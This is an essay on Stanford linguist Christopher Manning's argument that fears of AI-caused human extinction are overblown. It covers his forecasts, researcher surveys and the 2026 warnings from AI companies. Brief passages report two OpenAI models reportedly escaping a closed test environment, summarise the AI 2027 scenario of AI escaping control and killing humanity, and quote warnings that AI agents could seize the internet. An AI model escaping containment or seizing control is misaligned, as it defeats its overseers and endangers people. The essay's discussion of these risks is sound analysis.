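# Christopher Manning's view that fears of human extinction from AI are overblown

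## Who is Christopher Manning, and how did he talk about AI before the 2023 extinction statement?

Christopher Manning is an Australian-born computational linguist at Stanford University and a leading figure in natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. His work helped lead to large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. These models can answer questions, write and reason. Since 2023 he has argued that fears of human extinction from AI are overblown. He worries more about disinformation, bias, lost jobs and inequality.

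The wider dispute is about existential risk, the risk that something kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence "extinction statement", which ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Manning has set out his own view only in a short post, some interviews and some talks, so his remarks about AI systems from before the statement divided researchers in his field are a useful baseline.

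### Career

Manning comes from Bundaberg, Queensland, where his father designed and maintained machinery at a sugar plantation. He studied linguistics, computer science and mathematics at the Australian National University in the mid-1980s. At the time, researchers still wrote grammar rules and dictionaries for computers by hand. Manning came to think that computers should learn from language data instead, as he recalls in Stanford Engineering's *Laying the foundation for today's generative AI*, a university profile. While doing his PhD in linguistics at Stanford, he also worked at Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory. Researchers there looked for patterns in newspaper articles and parliamentary proceedings, which arrived by post on magnetic tape, a couple of million words at a time.

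He then taught this statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon University, spent some years at the University of Sydney and was back at Stanford by 1999. Around 2010 he changed direction and began to argue for neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. Percy Liang, a Stanford colleague, remembers "fierce resistance" to the idea in the field at the time. In 2012 Manning taught a tutorial on neural networks with Richard Socher and with Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the extinction statement.

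Two pieces of that work bear directly on today's models. The first is GloVe, which Manning helped to create. It represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it learns from the words that appear nearby in text. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. In *Riding the AI Wave*, Manning (2019) showed an audience the nearest neighbours that GloVe finds for "frog". They include "frogs", "toad" and "lizard", as well as "litoria" and "rana", which are genera of frogs, though nobody had given the program any information about zoology. The second is attention, a method that lets a network weigh the other words in a passage when it processes one of them. Manning's group worked on a simple form of attention in the 2010s. Researchers at Google then built the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, around the same idea in 2017.

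Manning founded the Stanford NLP Group and co-founded the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). His own page, Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning*, lists three successive Test of Time awards from his field's main professional association and the 2024 IEEE John von Neumann Medal. He directed the Stanford AI Lab from 2018 to 2025, according to Stanford AI Lab (2025), so he was head of one of the world's oldest AI laboratories when he spoke about AI in the run-up to the extinction statement.

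### Next-word prediction

Much of what Manning later argued about the limits of AI depends on how language models work. Manning, in *Generative AI*, a talk from late 2024, illustrates the training task with an unfinished sentence: "Ford plans to", followed by a blank. Training on that sentence goes roughly like this:

1. The program takes the sentence from a real text and hides the next word. Say the word is "build".
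2. The network converts the visible words into vectors, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
3. The program scores the result by the probability *p* that the network gave to the true word. The usual penalty is −ln *p*. If "build" got a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7.
4. The program works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the penalty, and adjusts every weight slightly so that "build" would score higher next time.

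Then it moves on to the next word, and repeats this billions of times. No person has to label anything, because the answers are already in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The finished model writes by running the second step, picking a likely word, adding it to the text and starting again.

Grammar helps with this seemingly trivial task, since the blank needs a verb. It also helps to know that Ford makes cars, and it would help to know whether Ford was hiring or closing plants that year. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) called the task "universal" for this reason: every kind of linguistic and worldly knowledge makes the predictions a little better, so training tends to build such knowledge into the weights.

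According to figures in Manning's talk, the first neural language model, in 2000, learned from 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large model that Meta released in 2024 learned from 15.6 trillion, nearly half a million times as many. A pure next-word predictor may respond to a question by continuing the text, for example with more questions, so OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on people's preferences between answers.

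### What he expected in 2022

*Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* appeared in the spring of 2022 in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, some months before ChatGPT's release. Most of it is a history of the field for general readers, but it also contains Manning's fullest account of how he understood language models, which he thought rather highly of.

He begins by arguing that a single human may not be much more intelligent than a chimpanzee, which can plan, use tools and beat people at short-term memory. What set humans apart was language, which connects many brains into one network, and later writing, which carries knowledge across time and distance. On this view, a machine that learns from text has access to much of what made people powerful.

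Manning also disagrees with the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because meaning ties words to things outside the text. He argues that someone who has only read that a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, resembles an oboe and is played at weddings still has some grasp of the word, thinner in some ways and richer in others than that of someone who has held one. If meaning is a network of connections and comes in degrees, he reasons, then language models have some. He writes that there can be "no doubt" of this, though he adds that what they have is often very incomplete.

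Before the extinction debate reached the newspapers, Manning had already rejected in print the idea that a language model only parrots its training text. Some people dismiss the danger of AI because they believe this, but Manning's doubts about catastrophe must have another basis.

The essay ends with a forecast. Manning and his Stanford colleagues had recently proposed the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. He expected a relatively small number of these to take over most information processing, perhaps even the control of robots, with users directing them in ordinary language. People would get their "first glimpses of a more general form of artificial intelligence" within the decade. He named three risks:

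- The groups able to build such models might gain "excessive power and influence".
- Many users might suffer from whatever biases the models contained.
- The size of the models and their training data would make it hard to tell whether a model was safe to use in a given setting.

Manning wrote that the models' eventual possibilities were "only dimly understood", but that the models would probably remain limited, "lacking a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning". He didn't explain in the essay why more data and larger networks, which had just produced so many abilities that nobody had planned, would not produce this one too.

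### A "shocking surprise"

Manning discussed ChatGPT in *The future of computational linguistics*, a 5 May 2023 episode of the podcast The Future of Everything. The host, fellow Stanford professor Russ Altman, asked whether ChatGPT had surprised people in the field or was the predictable result of decades of steady work. "It was a shocking surprise," Manning replied, according to Stanford Engineering's transcript.

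Manning granted that one can trace ChatGPT neatly back to older models that predict words. Researchers had used such models since the mid-1970s for speech recognition and spelling correction, and neural versions had existed since about 2000. But until 2017 or so, he said, everyone saw prediction as a low-level aid that made output more fluent, and nobody thought it was the way to get a machine to understand language or tell a whole story. Then, from 2018, researchers found that making the same models much bigger produced abilities "seemingly from nowhere". He compared this to striking a vein of gold and then digging as fast as you can.

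Although the question was about ChatGPT, the surprise Manning describes goes back to 2018, and his earlier work supports his account. In the 2019 talk, he proposed that research in the 2020s replace what he called "comparatively unstructured correlation engines" with networks whose design would push them to reason in steps. He did not propose scale as the direction. His example was the MAC network, which he had built with his student Drew Hudson. It answers a question about a picture by repeating a cycle in which one unit selects a part of the question to work on, another looks up the relevant information, and a third updates a memory. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple arranged shapes, it reached 86% accuracy after training on 70,000 examples, a tenth of the full set, compared with 51.6% for the best rival.

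That was a strong result, and it made designed structure look promising. The same slides record that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on 800 million words in June 2018 and GPT-2 on 40 billion in February 2019, a fifty-fold increase in eight months. Manning saw this trend but did not expect it to lead where it did. By 2021 he was giving a talk in whose title he said his field "has been overrun by large neural language models!", as listed in Stanford NLP Group's *A few talks by Christopher Manning*.

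By May 2023, Manning was most impressed that the newest models seemed to have "the beginnings of a model of the world". A world model here means an internal picture of a situation, including its people, objects and facts, that one can use to predict what will happen next. Manning gave the example of John, who knows something about his mortgage, is afraid to tell his wife because it will worry her, and confides in a friend. To answer well when asked what the friend should do on meeting John's wife, one must keep track of who knows what and who would mind. Manning said that a model could now reason about such a case as a person could.

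This is an example from conversation, not an experiment. He reported no test scores or comparison with people, and a model might get one such story right because it had read many like it. Still, the example doesn't fit well with his forecast of the year before. In 2019 he had hoped to get multi-step reasoning by designing networks for it. Now he was describing a fair amount of reasoning in a system trained mainly to predict words, although reasoning about a friend's discretion differs from careful logic.

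Manning told Altman that language models were already the best computational models of the world available, and that people in robotics were starting to use them to predict the results of actions. But he also called their world models "very poor" compared with a human's. He thought that improving them, and stopping language models from making things up, would probably take new designs as well as more scale.

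This surprise affects how much weight to give his later forecasts. Manning had correctly predicted the field's turn towards statistics and then, against resistance, its turn towards neural networks. But he and, by his account, everybody else in the field underestimated what would come from scaling up a method they already knew well. When a researcher with that experience says some further ability is far off, he should give reasons that others can check, since expertise alone did not prevent the last mistake. That mistake is not evidence that AI will be dangerous, because someone can badly underestimate how capable a system will become and still be right about what people will do with it.

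### Catastrophe in the early record

Neither the *Daedalus* essay nor the podcast contains a word about human extinction, or about people losing control of AI.

In the essay's case this proves little, because Manning spends only one sentence on risks of any kind. The podcast is better evidence, because Altman asked him directly what the major risks were and what could go wrong, and he could answer as he liked. He talked about cheap personalised persuasion, disinformation and bias, and about a Congress ill-equipped to regulate any of it. That was 25 days before the extinction statement. Extinction seems not to have been among the first dangers that came to his mind. But he did not call the fear exaggerated either, since Altman never raised it.

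His other writing from that spring is even more optimistic. In "The Reinvention of Work", a short essay from March 2023 in Stanford HAI's collection *Generative AI*, he imagines an analyst who asks for a map of voting patterns and economic growth and gets it in seconds instead of hours. He writes that AI will help people with their work in nearly all cases, much as washing machines made laundry easier. The closest he comes to a worry is saying that society will have to adjust once writing well is no longer rare.

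The larger question was not new to Manning in 2023. In the 2019 talk, he had put it on a slide: "Should we be afraid of an imminent 'singularity'?" The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer follow or steer events. Manning defined it more loosely, as machines having artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The slide gives no answer, but the ones around it suggest where he leaned. He told the audience to fear what powerful people would do with AI, and to fear the decline of human intelligence more than the rise of artificial intelligence. He said nothing there about survival. Five years later, in *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*, Manning (2024) put nearly the same question to his Stanford students, with another beneath it: "Would such an event threaten human survival?"

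## How did he answer the extinction statement, and does his answer hold up?

### The statement and its signatories

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) reported on the day it appeared that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it. They included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who led OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in neural networks. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, nobody from Meta signed, but a constitutional lawyer, a former president of Estonia and the environmentalist Bill McKibben did. News reports named perhaps a dozen signatories. Manning isn't among them, but the list is so long that he could have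 signed without being mentioned.

The Center for AI Safety kept the sentence short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a longer text can obscure its main message and that people might object to small details. Two months before the statement, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Altman had complained that it lacked technical nuance.

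The statement's drawback is that people could sign it and mean quite different things. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed it, and two days later explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should stop signing group statements. The law professor Ryan Calo, whose reaction appears in The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30*, agreed with the sentence only to the extent that AI speeds up existing trends such as inequality and unreliable information.

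People who signed the statement were willing to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they could do that without expecting AI to kill everyone, so nobody can refute Manning just by counting signatures.

### What Manning replied

Manning responded on Twitter around the first week of June 2023. This account of his post relies on a summary in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers by Andrew Ng, a fellow Stanford computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. According to Ng, Manning said that the AI community has a large, quiet majority busy building useful software. He said this majority does not share the views of a loud "AI Safety" camp that warns about existential risk, and thinks that people can mitigate "the risks".

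Ng admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and he put Manning first in a list of four commentators who had pushed back. The others make different arguments. The linguist Emily Bender calls talk of doom a distraction from harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Matteo Wong, writing in *The Atlantic*, calls it a decoy, and the investor Marc Andreessen sees a moral panic like those that greeted cars and lifts. Manning, at least in Ng's version, makes a claim about what most people in AI think and doesn't accuse anyone of distracting the public.

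That claim came when moderate voices were hard to hear. In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (2023), Meyer described three extreme positions competing for attention: fear of extinction, near-total hostility to the AI industry, and Andreessen's call to build as fast as possible. He thought a middle ground would be very difficult to find. Manning's answer, if Ng reports it fairly, is that most of the field already holds a moderate position.

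In the summary, "the risks" that people can mitigate could mean existential risks or everyday harms such as bias and false output. If Ng meant everyday harms, the sentence isn't about extinction. If he meant existential risks, then Manning's majority accepts that there is something to mitigate, as do the signers of the extinction statement. The two sides would then disagree about how large the risk is and how much attention it deserves, which is a narrower disagreement than "overblown" suggests.

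### Did his tone change?

In the podcast of 5 May, Manning talked about disinformation and bias without mentioning any rival camp. A month later, according to Ng, he described such a camp as loud and spoke for a majority opposed to it. The extinction statement came out between the two, which suggests that it provoked him.

Still, this comparison rests on one transcript and one paraphrase. People tend to speak more mildly in a long conversation with a friendly colleague than in a Twitter post, and "loud" may be Ng's word.

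Manning's main concern hardly changed between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 he told an audience to "Be afraid of what people with power will use AI to do". The matching slide in his 2024 lecture begins with "Worry about" instead of "Be afraid of", and mentions organizations as well as people. If anything, he expressed the concern a little more calmly in 2024.

The 2024 lecture adds two slides on the debate itself. Manning told his students that the argument over existential risk had "exploded into the mainstream", then showed a page about critics of extinction arguments from the *State of AI* report, an annual review of the field. The page quotes François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, as saying that no existing AI model or technique could represent an extinction risk, even if one extrapolates its capabilities far into the future. Joelle Pineau, then a senior researcher at Meta,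 calls the discussion "unhinged" and argues that anyone who puts an infinite cost on extinction can no longer discuss other outcomes rationally. Timnit Gebru argues that the discussion draws attention away from present harms. No slide in the lecture sets out the opposing case. This selection is fair evidence that Manning sympathized with the critics, though the slides do not record what he said while presenting them.

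### Is there a quiet majority?

Long before 2023, people were already arguing that most AI researchers aren't worried about AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists this claim among the reasons people give for not worrying. It quotes Dubhashi and Lappin, who thought the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future and said most researchers at the forefront of the field agreed.

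Whether Manning is right depends on what "sharing the views" of the safety crowd means. Someone can spend a career on translation software, give extinction a one in twenty chance, and think that disinformation deserves more money. That person belongs to Manning's majority if the test is funding priorities, but not if it is whether they see extinction as a real risk.

Manning is clearly right if the test is what people work on. Mowshowitz (2023), who is himself very worried about extinction, passes on an estimate in *AI #15*, an issue of his weekly roundup, that only about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI. The big AI conferences each draw thousands. But this is weak evidence about what the rest believe. Few doctors study pandemics, and that doesn't mean the others think pandemics are unlikely.

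The most relevant survey of researchers' beliefs comes from Manning's own field. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked natural language processing researchers whether they agreed with a series of contested statements. Of the 480 respondents, about two thirds had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. In that group, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

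Manning can fairly say this result supports him, since most of his colleagues did not agree. But more than a third of the field did, which is too large a share to be a loud fringe. The question also has limits, because a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war need not mean extinction, and "plausible" might mean 2% to one person and 30% to another.

In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for actual probabilities in a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51%, again depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet about two thirds thought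 superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones.

That last pair of results fits neither group in Ng's summary, because the typical researcher in this survey is optimistic but also sees roughly a 5% chance of disaster. The 5% figure is unreliable, since researchers have no record of past extinctions to calibrate against, small changes in wording moved the answer, and only a minority of those invited took part. Even so, these answers make it hard to believe that most researchers give the idea no weight. A 5% chance of human extinction would be ample reason to make preventing it a priority.

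A smaller and more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), helps to explain why researchers differ. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) Of its 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Many respondents therefore had a view on the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Participants also received reading material on AI safety, but changed their positions only modestly, if at all. Their views on the seriousness of the risk correlated strongly with their views on when people should build AGI.

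If the arguments barely change people's minds, a majority among experts is weaker evidence than it looks, whichever side has it. The same survey cites AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which looks at problems in present systems that might get worse, and a philosophical approach, which asks what extremely advanced systems would be like. People who build useful software will mostly lean towards the engineering approach. Their extensive knowledge of the systems they have built gives them no special insight into systems that nobody has built yet.

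Manning's claim probably holds up best on priorities. Many of the public reactions to the statement came from researchers who wanted more attention for present harms, and none of these surveys shows a majority that puts extinction ahead of everything else. About 70% of respondents in the 2023 survey wanted AI safety research to get more priority than it was getting, which is a much weaker demand than putting extinction first. But the extinction statement doesn't put extinction first either. It places it "alongside" other risks. When the Center for AI Safety announced the statement, it added that AI poses many other "important and urgent risks", including misinformation, bias and job losses, and that societies can manage several at once.

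### The warnings of 2026

In Ng's summary, the people who build things are not the people who worry about extinction. That claim was already doubtful in 2023, when the heads of leading laboratories signed the statement, and by 2026 it was hard to defend.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

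In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's main safety teams, publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together might be able to seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

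Many people who build AI are worried, and many of them have seen models that outsiders haven't. But people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to apply for laboratory jobs, so those in universities and ordinary software firms may well think otherwise. Laboratory staff also stand to lose money if development slows, which could bias them the other way. Asking for tools to control the pace of development doesn't commit a signatory to any particular probability of extinction, and Schneier's case is a good reason not to read too much into a signature.

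We can learn even less from the public reaction. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation in February had drawn about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had made the public more receptive, and cites research on how beliefs can spread just because people keep hearing them. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is no evidence for either side.

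The letter and the resignations show that the majority, if it still exists, can no longer be identified with the people who build AI. Measuring its current size would require a survey of the whole field.

### Can people mitigate the risks?

The other half of Manning's reported answer is a claim about what people can do, and its most familiar support is the history of earlier technologies. Air travel is one example, though it is not part of Ng's summary. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders and work out the cause. Regulators then order a change to the design or to pilot training, and airlines apply it to every aircraft of that type. Over decades, this process has turned flying from a dangerous way to travel into a very safe one.

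The method needs a great deal of experience to show how often a rare disaster happens, as road safety illustrates. American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each death. In 2023 the self-driving car company Cruise had just passed two million miles, as Mowshowitz notes. Human drivers would cause about 0.02 deaths on average over that distance. Cruise's record of one crash and a few minor incidents was encouraging about everyday safety but gave almost no evidence about fatal accidents.

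The main objection to relying on past technologies is that nobody would be left to hold an inquiry after extinction. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of an irreversible disaster is 1% a year and never improves. The chance of at least one in fifty years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If safety work halves the yearly risk every ten years, the total falls to about 18%, but engineers would have to make each improvement without ever having seen the disaster they were trying to prevent. Mowshowitz makes a related point when he writes that self-driving cars pose no existential risk, while most present methods for controlling AI will probably fail just when people need them. He adds that he may be wrong about this.

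Those who are less worried reply that smaller failures will come first. Schneier made this argument in a 2018 book and repeated it when he explained why he signed the statement. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who jokes that people will build annoying machines first, then belligerent ones, and only later really dangerous ones. Schneier expected to see any new security risk coming "long before" it arrived. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the statement with a similar argument. He said that nobody yet had a credible blueprint for human-level AI, and that once somebody did, people would find ways to make it safe.

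An essay on AI risk in Quartz points out that regulators test banks against financial crises that may never happen, and that cities write earthquake codes in advance. These precautions are better models for AI than the airline inquiry because they are in place before the worst case happens. But they still rely on earlier crises and earthquakes that people survived and could study.

The events of 2026 bear out the first part of the reply. Two models reportedly got out of a test environment, nobody died, and many of the people who build such systems took it as a warning, as Brooks and Schneier had predicted. But people may ignore a warning. McKibben, explaining why he had signed the statement, recalled watching the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier. Even a warning that people heed is only useful if engineers know how to fix the fault and have time to do it. Amodei was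 talking about months, and Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

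## Why does he doubt that superintelligence is near?

Hubinger's admission matters most if superintelligence is close, and Manning doesn't think it is. He rejected the idea of an AI takeover before the extinction statement was published. In January 2023 the University of Amsterdam gave him an honorary doctorate, and van den Beukel (2023), in *Honorary doctor Chris Manning*, asked him about Elon Musk's claim that AI threatens humanity more than nuclear weapons do. Manning replied that several prominent people, "all white men by the way", wanted to talk about AI taking over the planet, but said, "I see no reason why this would happen." He thought the obsession with superintelligent AI was partly a way to avoid the problems of 2023.

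That was more than four months before the extinction statement. The statement may have prompted his Twitter post, but it can't have turned him against people who warn of extinction.

Manning gave no argument in that interview for why a takeover is unlikely. He gave his reasons in different places over the next three years, and made his boldest forecast in a talk in Singapore.

### The narrow path

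On 23 April 2025 he gave a talk at the Large Model Safety Workshop titled "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear", according to Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025). This account of the talk relies on one listener's published notes, so some of the wording may be the listener's. Bengio spoke at the same workshop about the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents.

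According to the notes, Manning's example of cavalier building was a Paris speech in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, promised that his government would not hold AI back. His example of paralysing fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters had published earlier that month. In it, AI systems take over AI research, outperform people at everything and escape human control around the end of 2027. Robots then rapidly industrialize the world, and in one of the two endings the AI kills humanity with a bioweapon.

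He sorted risks into those that safety measures in the models can reduce, those that come from social upheaval, and those labelled "science fiction" or "existential". The notes give two reasons for the last label. One is that stories like *AI 2027* repeat old science-fiction themes that come easily to people. That might explain why people would believe the stories even if they were false, but it doesn't show that they are false. The other is that "the Humanoids race did not work out". He probably meant the half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing four days earlier, which most of the robots failed to finish. That is some evidence against a sudden robot economy, but robots come late in *AI 2027*, and its early steps all happen in software.

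According to the notes, Manning said that no singularity is imminent: "Not this decade, not next decade, maybe not even ever." If one comes, he said, it will happen gradually over decades.

Taken literally, that rules out a singularity before 2040. He seems to have been more cautious in a 2023 question-and-answer session at Stanford. As the profile *Lessons from Chris Manning* summarizes it, he called confident predictions that AI would surpass people at almost every task by 2030 "irrational exuberance", but did not rule out progress in the long run. These are different forecasts, because an AI could surpass people at nearly every task without improving itself at a runaway pace. It could also be dangerous without doing either, so even if Manning is right about the singularity, he could still be wrong about extinction.

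### Who gets language models wrong?

According to the notes, Manning said in Singapore that Yann LeCun underrates language models, and that executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, overrate them because they mistake benchmark scores for real-world effects.

He explained his quarrel with LeCun a year later, in Latent Space's April 2026 podcast interview *Moonlake*. LeCun is "a dear friend", he said, but has "never appreciated the power of language". According to Manning, LeCun thinks that intelligence is basically visual and that language carries much less information than the eyes do. Manning answered with the chimpanzee comparison from his *Daedalus* essay. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he called language a cognitive tool that lets people reason abstractly through long chains of cause and effect.

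LeCun also argues that a system that produces one token at a time can never have a consistent picture of the world. Manning doubts this because the same weights produce every token. He thinks one can regard the weights as a single joint model of what the system understands, and that this could plausibly be the basis of a world model.

This reply weakens his case that superintelligence is far off. Many people believe that because they regard language models as a dead end, but Manning can't use that argument. If language is what lifted people so far above chimpanzees, machines that have learned to use it may have already taken one of the harder steps toward superintelligence.

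His evidence against the executives included figures on programming, but the notes seem to have combined two separate results. They describe the claim that AI will replace most programmers as "partly valid", then credit Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, with upgrading old Java code and making junior developers 26% faster, with only marginal gains for senior ones. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in August 2024 that the assistant had cut the average time to upgrade an application from about 50 days of a developer's work to a few hours, a far bigger gain than 26%. The 26% matches a result in a 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues on field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Across nearly 5,000 developers of all experience levels, access to Copilot raised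 the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. The experiments did not test Amazon Q.

It also describes an early kind of tool, which offered suggestions while a person wrote the program. Later systems can take on a whole programming task, so the small gains for experienced developers in that experiment are weak evidence of how much AI helps them now.

### What does he think is missing?

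The best source for his technical reasons is *Large Language Models in 2025* (Manning, 2025), his slides from a Stanford workshop that February. On a slide about "the rest of the 21st Century", he predicted further big breakthroughs, without dates, and listed what AI still needed: memory for particular events, deliberate reasoning about new problems, better planning, better world models, lower power use, and learning from less data. He had also discussed possible successors to the language model on a podcast, TWIML AI's *Language Understanding and LLMs with Christopher Manning* (2024).

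**Hallucination.** In the 2023 podcast with Russ Altman, Manning explained why models present false statements as fact. Training teaches a model to produce the most likely next words. These are usually true if the model has learned the facts, but otherwise they are just typical of that kind of text. He suggested that a model asked for a biography of Altman might state that he had a PhD from MIT and a first job at Columbia, because a Stanford professor probably would, though both are wrong. Manning expected engineers to make such errors rarer, but thought that a real solution needed "more profound architectural advances", according to Stanford Engineering's transcript. He had noticed that a model could often identify its own false statements if someone asked it afterwards how sure it was, which meant it had useful information about its reliability that it wasn't using as it wrote.

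This matters for danger because errors add up. If an agent (a model that takes actions on its own) gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In his 2025 slides, Manning names accuracy as the key issue for agents. But the calculation assumes that the agent never detects a mistake, and he was already showing his audience a model that did. Asked for two three-digit palindromes that add up to a four-digit one, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 tried 888 + 888, rejected it because 1776 is not a palindrome, and hundreds of lines later reached 202 + 909 = 1111. R1 is still a transformer, and it learned to check its work through further training, without the new architecture that Manning had thought necessary in 2023.

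**World models.** Manning told Latent Space that a system has a world model only if it can predict the effects of an action, ideally minutes ahead. Video generators produce beautiful pictures without this ability. Manning and his co-authors point out in a March 2026 essay, which one of them shared online (Goodfellow, 2026), that solid objects in such videos still float in mid-air or pass through each other. More video may not fix this, because ordinary footage shows what happened but doesn't record which actions caused it. Manning would rather have models work with abstract descriptions, which he thinks might need a hundred-thousandth of the data. Moonlake, the startup he was representing, is betting on this approach, so he has an interest in the view that scale alone is too slow.

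Of his reasons, this one bears most directly on danger, because a system that can't foresee the results of its actions can't plan to defeat people. But the argument works best for the physical world. On a computer network, an agent types a command and reads the result, so every action comes with a record of its consequences, which is the data Manning finds missing from video. A world model also doesn't have to be very good to be useful. According to *Lessons from Christopher Manning*, a second profile, he has applied the statistician George Box's remark about wrong but useful models to the world models of both people and machines.

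Children learn to speak from far less language than AI models are trained on. If a child hears 100 million words by adolescence, a rough but common estimate, then Meta's 2024 model was trained on about 150,000 times as much. Manning also notes in his slides that a brain runs on about 17 watts, while a single H100 chip needs 700. Meta used 16,000 of these chips to train its model.

These comparisons show that language models learn very differently from people, but they provide little evidence about how dangerous the models could be. A company has to train a model only once and can then run thousands of copies with the same knowledge, whereas nobody can copy a well-educated child. The cost of electricity might slow development or limit the number of copies, but it doesn't limit how capable each copy can be.

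Manning complains that people "confuse being knowledgeable with being intelligent". He defines intelligence as the ability to learn and use a range of techniques to solve problems and reach goals in an uncertain, changing world. By this standard, a model that has read everything may still not be very intelligent, because it must also handle situations it hasn't read about. The distinction is fair, and it is somewhat relevant to how dangerous an AI could be, because people would change their defences during an attack. But an AI that adapted well enough to get around computer security could do great harm, even if it adapted less well than a child does in a kitchen.

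### How have his expectations held up?

Manning's expectation about reasoning has held up worst. In 2022 he expected models to stay weak at careful logic, and in February 2025 he still listed deliberate reasoning about new problems among the missing breakthroughs. Five months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which is a gold-medal score. The problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs in ordinary language, which takes the kind of reasoning he had thought was missing.

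Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a checker can immediately reject each false step. No comparable check exists for predictions about how a government or a crowd will react. So success in mathematics does little to settle Manning's points about memory for events, learning from little data and foreseeing consequences in the physical world.

His forecast about the singularity depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. His own startup, Moonlake, hopes for something similar. Fan-yun Sun, one of its founders, joined Manning in the April 2026 Latent Space interview and said the company was "striving towards basically a self-improving system" and needed to hire people to set it up. This is still only an aim, and a system that gets better at building game worlds is a long way from a singularity.

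Suppose such systems do a share *f* of research work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If *f* is 25%, that is only about 1.3 times as fast, and the real gain would be smaller because supervised work takes time. If *f* is 90%, research goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast.

The early part of that curve fits Manning's picture of gradual change. But change could still speed up sharply later, since nearly all the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. Those tasks may be the hardest, and experiments that need scarce computers will take time whether people or AI design them. Nobody can yet say that his forecast for this decade is wrong. But models now reason better than he expected, which makes the forecast harder to believe than it was in April 2025. Even then, he was too confident in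 extending it to 2040.

Some eminent researchers still call superintelligence science fiction. In late September, after the summer's alarms, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it is "a science-fiction term" and that such talk does harm when it becomes the dominant discourse. Manning does not appear to have revised or repeated his forecast in public during 2026. His interview that April was about building world models, and any account of his current view on superintelligence would be a guess.

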